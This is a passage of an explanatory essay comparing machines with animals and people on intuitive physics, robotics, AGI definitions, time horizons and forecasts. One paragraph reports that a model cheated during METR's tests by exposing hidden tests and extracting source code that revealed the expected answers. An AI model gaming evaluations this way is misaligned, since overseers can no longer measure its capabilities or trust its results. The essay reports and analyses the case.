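Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on animated containers. Before this training, it predicted that the ball would be in the box when it opened in 5% of cases; afterward, it did so in 100%, and it did not predict a ball in boxes that had never held one. So the failure comes from how developers trained the program, and fixing it takes little extra training, at least in simple animated scenes. The extra training also raised the IntPhys score from 84% to 93%. But so did extra training without containers, so a higher IntPhys score is poor evidence of a better understanding of hidden objects.

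That weakens the claim that understanding "emerges" from watching videos. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) gives another reason to doubt it. A program's measured surprise can be higher for the impossible video because of something in the background. Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event took place and measured surprise only there. One program had learned from head cameras worn by infants and young children. Partway through its training, the ordinary and local methods gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, its surprise was higher for the impossible video overall, but not where the impossible event happened.

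The same figures imply that, after watching only about 180 hours of video, the program was right on 44% of pairs by the ordinary method and 47% by the local one, no better than chance. After about 1,500 hours, the two methods agreed on 89% of pairs, but accuracy had improved only modestly, so the program has not yet learned the expectations a baby forms from roughly the same kind of visual experience.

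### Producing what happens next

Another approach is to have a video-generating program continue a real scene. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They gave each program up to three seconds of the film, or a single frame, and had it generate the next five seconds. The score, Physics-IQ, depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and on how closely the generated pictures match the real film.

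No two real runs of an experiment are identical, so Motamed and colleagues filmed each experiment twice and set 100% at the agreement between the two films. The best video-generating program scored 29.5%. The 100% mark is not a human standard, and there is no human score because people can't produce video from their heads. A person who knew that a duck would stop a row of falling dominoes might still draw them falling a little too early, and so lose points. The scores are less telling than the finding that the programs with the most realistic pictures did not have the best physics.

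There is some reason to doubt the exact scores. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), who include two of the test's original creators, checked its 198 scored films in *Physics-IQ Verified* and corrected more than half. In 69, the written description was unclear or wrong, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When they retested six newer programs with the corrections, most scores rose and the order changed, with Wan 2.2, a Chinese program, falling from first place to third. Given the original description of a rubber duck sitting still on a table, Wan 2.2 had produced a video in which a hand appears and interferes with the duck.

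Zhang and colleagues took some automatic measurements, but they ranked 14 programs by having 20 people compare their videos. The scenes involve objects that go behind screens or into boxes, or that hit barriers. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the program has to show each object still in its own box. The researchers trained their own program on a large collection of such scenes, and it came third overall, close behind two commercial systems. The ratings imply that people would prefer the commercial systems' videos to its videos about 56% of the time. The ranking doesn't measure how often any of the programs gets the physics right.

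Frontier models do better on written physics questions than on problems shown as video. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made on written questions. They found that many of the faults lay in the tests, and the leading tests are nearly too easy to be useful. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses videos, so a model has to see what is happening as well as know the relevant law. The best of the six models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged about 0.50 out of 1. Machines are therefore much better at university physics than at the physics infants learn in their first months.

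### The Animal-AI Environment

Animals act on their physical knowledge as well as using it to understand what they see. The Animal-AI Environment, first released in 2019, tests whether a program can use physical understanding to reach a goal. The program steers a ball one unit wide around a simulated square arena 40 units across. Green and yellow spheres stand for food. Entering a red zone ends the attempt, and the score falls steadily with time.

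Its 900 tasks copy experiments from animal psychology and fall into ten levels. In the easiest, the program only has to go straight to food it can see. Later levels add walls, ramps and tunnels, then food that goes out of sight, and finally food that the program can reach only by using another object as a tool. More than 60 teams entered programs in a 2019 competition without having seen the tasks.

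In a typical hidden-food task, a green sphere rolls across the arena and disappears behind a wall. To get it, the program has to remember where the sphere went and go round the end of the wall, which may mean moving away from the food at first. A program that has only learned to steer towards green has nothing to steer towards once the sphere is hidden, so it may stop, circle or search the wrong side of the arena until time runs out.

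Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each step the model received a picture from the ball's point of view and replied with commands to go a certain distance or turn by a certain angle, and it could also write out its reasoning. Each model tried four tasks from every level three times. The researchers compared the results with those of 59 children aged six to ten who had played the same 40 tasks in an earlier study.

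The children did better at every level. The language models passed some of the tasks in the first two levels and occasionally succeeded at higher levels, but they passed almost nothing in the hardest ones. They never beat the ten best programs from the 2019 competition, though those programs also did very badly when food was hidden or when reaching it required a tool. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

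Some of this failure comes from poor steering. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food, went past it and had to turn back and try again. They saw only one picture after each command, so a model that turned right round could miss food it passed while turning. A mouse that could see only between movements would also do badly. The models were also limited to 30 commands per attempt, and they started every task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next. The study therefore can't show whether a model failed because it didn't understand that food persists or because it couldn't steer well enough to reach it.

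These models are also more than two years old, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it is one of the few that could give an animal, a child and a machine the same task. So far, it has been used to compare machines only with children and other programs, not with animals such as mice.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Most of the leading general-purpose robots now run on vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and output the next second or so of arm movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on thousands of demonstrations in which people steer robot arms by remote control.

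The American company Physical Intelligence (2025) tested its π0.5 model on robots in homes that were not in the training data. It had trained the model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with much more data from other sources. In the new homes, the robots put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, and tried to make beds. The company mostly measured how much of a task the robots completed, a more lenient measure than counting full successes, and acknowledged that they didn't always succeed on the first try. The model did better in new homes when its training data covered more homes.

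Its next major result, in November 2025, came from letting robots practise and learn from their own mistakes, which roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. The improved model made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks, though it had practised them.

Outside tests have produced lower scores, though on different models and tasks. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model on tasks they made up, and it completed a little over 40% of a task on average. It sometimes froze mid-task. The researchers blamed this partly on its lack of memory, since it chose each movement from the current camera images alone. Such a robot can't keep track of an object that goes behind a box. In a Stanford-led contest that year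 with 50 long household tasks in a simulated home, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

Videos of home robots are weaker evidence than any of these trials, because a person may be controlling the robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, an employee with a virtual-reality headset was steering it, and the robot took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

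A 90% success rate isn't enough for a robot that works alone. Moravec wrote in Scientific American that customers for industrial robots wanted at least six months without a problem. They sent back machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A robot that does one task every ten minutes for eight hours a day does about 8,600 tasks in six months. To fail only once, it would have to succeed at 99.99% of them. At 90%, it would fail about five times a day.

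Animals also fail often, and a cat misses many of the mice it chases. But animals nearly always recover by themselves, while a robot that has wedged its arm in a drawer often needs a person to free it. Developers seldom publish how often their robots need human help, though this would be more useful than the success rate for comparing robots with animals.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec noticed in the 1980s that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are easy for computers, while tasks any toddler or animal does without effort, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

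His explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect the brain's machinery for recognising things and getting around, because animals that were bad at either did not survive. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, so people do it with brain circuits that evolved for other purposes, and do it so clumsily that computers easily beat them. On this view, perception feels easy only because the hard work is unconscious.

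The success of language models suggests a second explanation, which is a shortage of data on physical tasks. People have written down a great deal of what they think but almost nothing about how hard they grip a cup. Developers can download trillions of words to teach a machine to write, but to teach it to wash dishes they have to pay people to wash dishes with robot arms.

If the trouble is mainly a shortage of data, money and time should fix it, as they did for speech and face recognition, which were also once hard for machines. If evolution's long search produced something that developers don't know how to make machines learn from examples, progress from more data may be slow. The paradox doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it only describes which tasks machines happened to master first, and it has many exceptions.

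### Brooks on touch, and the laboratories' answers

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies such as Tesla and Figure are collecting the wrong data. They plan to teach robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos of people at work, but the videos show only where the fingers go and contain no information about touch.

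Brooks says that the smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman picks up a match and lights it in a few seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she takes about four times as long, though her sight and muscles are unaffected.

He also disputes the analogy with earlier successes. He argues that networks learned to recognise speech and images from raw examples only because engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in a form that suits human senses. Nobody has done the same for touch, so networks have no equivalent recordings to learn from.

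In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its robots on a list of chores that another roboticist had proposed as an "Olympics" for humanoid robots, including washing a greasy pan, using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. It trained its model on less than nine hours of demonstrations per task. The robots succeeded about half the time on average, even though they had simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch in the fingertips. Cameras on the wrists probably make up for some of the missing touch, since they can show a sponge being squashed.

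Figure's latest robot has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect a force of three grams, which suggests it agrees with Brooks that touch matters. Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, and that its models improved predictably with more data. This is a good reply to the complaint that data is scarce, but it does less to address the complaint that the data leaves out what the hand feels.

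Both sides have a financial interest in this dispute, since Brooks runs a company whose warehouse robots are not humanoid and the laboratories need investors. On the evidence so far, Brooks is wrong if he means that robots can't do useful work with their hands by sight. He is probably right that sight alone won't give them a human hand's skill, because people who lose their sense of touch are clumsy even though they can still see. Touch matters for animals too. A mouse finds its way in the dark largely with its whiskers, so a mechanical mouse that relied on cameras would at least need good lighting.

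### Scoring the ladders

Moravec expected person-sized robots with minds like a lizard's by 2010. In Scientific American he wrote that they would vacuum, dust, deliver packages, take out the rubbish and do almost any other simple chore they were programmed for, but would cope only with situations the program covered. But in 2010 household robots mostly vacuumed floors, and they navigated by bumping into furniture. The first robots that could try a range of chores in a home they hadn't seen appeared around 2025, and they were still too unreliable to leave unsupervised.

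Robots have gained some of the abilities that Moravec expected of his mouselike and monkeylike robots before becoming as dependable as he expected the lizardlike ones to be. His mouselike robots would learn from reward and punishment, and his monkeylike robots would rehearse tasks in a simulation before trying them. Developers now use both methods. Four-legged robots routinely learn to walk in simulation by trial and error, and Physical Intelligence's robots improved by practice.

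Kaku told Der Spiegel that Honda's ASIMO, then "the best robot around", had the intelligence of a cockroach, and that robots as intelligent as mice would follow in "10, 20, 30 years", or between 2022 and 2042. The earliest date has passed without such a robot, and the latest is sixteen years away. No robot can yet keep itself running for months in a strange building, as mice do. Kaku's wording is loose enough, however, that a lenient judge could say the forecast has already come true. Four-legged robots can scurry over rubble, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which is somewhat like looking for food, although its owner chose where to put the charger.

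Machines have not developed in the order of either man's ladder. A language model can explain how a mouse's whiskers work, while a robot running on a similar model can lose track of a sock that is behind a chair.

### Where machines are ahead, where they are behind and where nobody has looked

Machines are far ahead of every animal at anything that involves language, calculation or written knowledge. They are also ahead at some physical tasks that have a clear goal and allow plenty of practice. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat champion human pilots in a race through gates in Abu Dhabi. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a flat more accurately than its owner could by drawing it.

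Robots are behind animals at keeping track of things they can't see, at touch, at recovering from mistakes and at learning from a few tries. The last gap is easy to miss because nine hours of demonstrations for a single chore is very little for machine learning, but a mouse needs to find the water only ten times to learn. A fairer comparison would also include the mouse's evolution and the robot's training on a large part of the web.

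Researchers have no agreed way to compare robots with animals at much of what animals do, such as foraging, judging whether a stranger is dangerous and raising young. None of the tests described here includes mice. A reasonable test of Kaku's comparison with a mouse would be to release robots for a month in an occupied building, with power sockets in unknown places and residents who could shut doors and move furniture. Researchers would count how many robots were still running at the end, and could put mice in the same building for comparison.

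## How close current systems come to human-level intelligence

No robot can look after itself as well as a mouse, but the best language models of 2026 outperform most people and quite a few experts at mathematics and programming. How close that brings them to human-level intelligence depends heavily on the definition. A machine with human-level intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people who argue about whether AGI has arrived often have different standards in mind.

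### Standards from lenient to strict

The most lenient standard is passing tests meant for people, such as professional exams, and language models met it years ago. A person's good exam result suggests abilities beyond those the exam covers, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this work. A model's abilities don't necessarily go together as a person's do, so a model that passes a law exam may still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

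Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a broader standard. To count as AGI under their definition, a system must be at least as versatile and as capable at mental work as a well-educated adult. Following a theory that psychologists built from human test results, they divide cognition into ten areas, each worth ten points. They gave two of OpenAI's models these scores:

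| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The 57% score is out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but the table still shows how much the total depends on how the scores are combined. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero. Full marks in mathematics require only the level of an educated adult, so models' later achievements in research mathematics cannot raise the total. A system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would get 90%, even though it could never learn a colleague's name. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*,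 objects to the equal weights for this reason and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent.

Other definitions concern learning or work. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters go further and require a machine to outperform good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

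### Tasks that take a person days

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured horizons on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and it gives each model six attempts at each one. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

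P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The chance of success P is one half when the task length t equals the horizon h, and 80% when (t/h)^k is 1/4. If k were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 4 hours at 80% and less than ten minutes at 99%. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

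A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and in May published a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To find where success drops to half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but this model fails few, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. METR also uses experts' estimates of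 how long some tasks take people, because nobody has reliably timed people on those tasks.

Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended so much on how METR treated these runs that it was of little use.

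In November METR released a revised set of tasks, some far longer than before and some more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. That would be about a tenfold increase each year, but the figures are second-hand.

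A model with a one-week time horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a week. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new contractor who knows nothing about the project, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't check.

### Research mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems at about the level of their own research, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 98% on a second version of the set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

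The two scores are not quite comparable because they come from different versions of the set. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture (about covering networks with loops), which had no known proof for the model to memorise.

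Astra is far better than an educated adult at this kind of work. But it still works on problems it is given, while mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with unfamiliar games. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try an action, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder puzzles. The games involve no language and assume only basic knowledge of the kind infants have about objects. *Schema* (2026) reports that there are 25 public games and two further sets of 55 that ARC Prize doesn't release for general use.

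The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that every frontier model scored below 1% on its games in March 2026. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model that needs more actions than the baseline loses credit quadratically, so one that takes twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit.

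In September Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

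Memory seems to matter much more here than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI argued in July that retaining a model's reasoning measures its abilities more accurately. That is reasonable if the comparison is with people, who remember their earlier reasoning as they work through a problem. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to work in the Standard harness, which is also the only fair way to compare developers. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol got that score in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times as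 high as Sol's score.

At its maximum setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

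### Where the best models still fail

Success rates on real work are much lower than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, but even a generous reading puts the 50% horizon at perhaps a tenth of a working week.

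In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they select clean tasks with checkable answers. He also finds that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He is probably right that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but progress at OpenAI was not slow, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

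The success rate depends a lot on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists OpenAI's scores for Astra on two tests of long computer tasks. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves administering computer systems and writing software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which an agent carries a business process through several applications. On an independent average of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did no better than Sol, and it did worse at customer support and reasoning across long documents.

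Research is a harder test because nobody can mark it automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to run the model and extra money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on each question as they would any submission.

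The human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering unaided, and its early ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. It asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times. They found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. It left more than half of its budget for running the model unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with it.

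Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A human researcher given six days might have failed too, since the original authors took months, but Kirgis and colleagues did not make that comparison. Still, a good researcher would at least have spent the money or changed the plan, so the failures look more like poor judgement than lack of time.

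Later models produced similar results on METR's new tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is difficult when success takes months to judge.

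Memory is perhaps the most basic gap. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and using the model normally doesn't change them. A model can work from notes or a very long conversation, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and this may be enough for many jobs, since people also rely on notes. But an employee with ten years' experience knows far more than any notes contain, and a model can't gain such experience by doing the job. Developers can retrain a model on what it has done, but that is a separate process from the model's work.

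### Gaps that have narrowed

Several large gaps between models and people have narrowed in little more than a year, including the gap on everyday errands such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten. OpenAI tests models on these errands using tasks and marking schemes from about 100 users, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
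|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's everyday tasks | 49.3% (model of December 2025) | 80% (model of September 2026) |

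OpenAI runs the last three tests on its own models, and every row shows a test that someone already knew how to mark. No comparable series exists for research judgement or learning on the job, so nobody can say how fast those gaps are closing, or whether they are. Newer models can also have new weaknesses. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways.

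The verdict on the best models of late 2026 therefore depends on the standard:

| Standard | Do the best models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Passing exams meant for people | Yes |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas | Probably not, because of memory |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | In some puzzle games, but not in general |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No good evidence that they do |
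| Outperforming good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No, since they fail at AI research |

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". He argues that one model reached the top of tests in several quite different fields. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score, and point out that it changed some published figures after the launch. OpenAI's own evidence is a stronger reason to doubt Brockman's claim. In its November report, OpenAI calls people "a core part of the AI research loop". The test closest to its own definition of AGI is GDPval, which covers workplace tasks, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7%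 and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, AI that doubles the speed of human researchers is still far from replacing them.

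ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. ARC Prize plans harder tests. The objection that it keeps moving the target has some force, because if models can go from below 1% to nearly full marks in six months, a low score on the next test will be weak evidence of a lasting gap. However, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard to suit the result.

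*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists Gary Marcus, who defended Cyc with Lenat, as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly on anything really new, and that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules. Astra's success at private games with unknown rules is the best evidence against the first claim. The second claim has held up better. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in an algebraic shorthand it invented along the way. Marcus could fairly say that symbols were necessary, but a neural network produced them without anyone building them in.

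Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human level, however large they become. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each piece of text a model writes has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer n pieces long is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 in 10,000 and n at 100,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. The weak point is the assumption that these errors can't be corrected. Models that check their work often find and correct their mistakes, and time horizons of many hours would be impossible if they didn't. LeCun's argument fits the research agents better, because they kept to their plan after noticing that it was failing.

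LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. But people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so human intelligence in general can't depend on this visual data, though a robot may still need it. LeCun's alternative is a program that learns to predict what happens in the world. V-JEPA follows his design, but it lost track of a hidden ball within a quarter of a second, so his alternative is so far less convincing than his criticism of language models.

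### Whether machines have climbed the ladder in the wrong order

Kaku expected machines to reach the intelligence of insects first, then mice, monkeys and finally people. If this is a forecast about separate abilities, it has already failed, because he didn't expect a machine to surpass most mathematicians before it could match a mouse at finding its way around.

His ladder may instead concern whole minds, with a machine counting as human-level only when it can do nearly everything a person can. In that case, whether machines will reach mouse level before human level is still unsettled, because none has reached human level under the stricter definitions. His order would clearly be wrong if a system outperformed professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation while robots still couldn't do what a mouse does. That now looks quite possible, since the remaining gaps in office work have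 little to do with physical ability.

Kaku's order might turn out to be partly right, because language models lack several abilities that animals have. A mouse remembers today what it learned yesterday, and when one route is blocked it tries another. Models do badly at storing new memories, and the research agents spent days on an approach that wasn't working. If machines need these abilities to close the remaining gap with humans, developers will have to build them first, although the machines may never need bodies to use them.

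## Forecasts of when, and how the claim's date compares

Kaku never explained how he got "late in this century". To derive a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing it would take to create a thinking machine, then work out when someone could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt in *Draft report on AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Her biological-anchors model bases its estimates of the computing needed on brains, genomes and evolution.

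Cotra forecast "transformative AI", software that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by making the world economy grow ten times as fast. A machine could do that without matching people at everything, but many readers treat her dates as dates for human-level AI. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes her task as forecasting human-level AI.

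### From operations to a date

In the model, the machine becomes affordable in the first year when

spending on one training run × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed.

Cotra used six estimates of the operations needed. The lowest starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest is the number performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^41. Three estimates in between assume a neural network that needs somewhat more computing power than a brain. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. A longer wait means more operations for each round of feedback. The sixth assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

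According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and that this number would double every two and a half years before levelling off at about a million times the 2020 figure. Cotra also assumed that developers would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, then double their spending every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the richest country. Better methods would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit.

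These assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26, so this part of the forecast was very close.

A simplified version shows how the inputs produce a date. Suppose training the machine takes 10^33 operations with 2025 methods, well inside Cotra's range. The implied 2025 training run is too small by a factor of 2.5 million, or about 21 doublings. Rising spending adds half a doubling a year, cheaper computing adds 0.4, and better methods add another 0.4 if they halve the requirement every two and a half years. Together they add 1.3 doublings a year, which closes the gap in about 16 years, in 2041.

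An end to chip scaling would delay the forecast date by keeping the price of an operation from falling. If that price had stopped falling in 2025, only 0.9 doublings a year would remain, from higher spending and better methods. Spending would reach its limit in about 2043, assuming the American economy produces $30 trillion a year and grows by 3% annually, and progress would then slow further. The date would move from 2041 to 2054, still well before Kaku's. The delay would be longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, the most valuable improvements in method depend on ever larger training runs. If methods stopped improving altogether, spending alone would take centuries to close the gap.

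Cotra's model estimates when Kaku's first condition will be met, but it has no separate input for the second, common sense. Cotra assumed that a large enough network, trained for long enough on suitable tasks, would learn whatever everyday knowledge it needed. A forecaster who doubts this can only give more weight to the highest estimates or to the 10% probability set aside for all of them being too low.

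### How Cotra's date moved

Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she brought it forward to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 essay on her model. He thinks most of her assumptions held up better than her critics' did, but that her original date is no longer plausible. He says people who expect current methods to succeed now give dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

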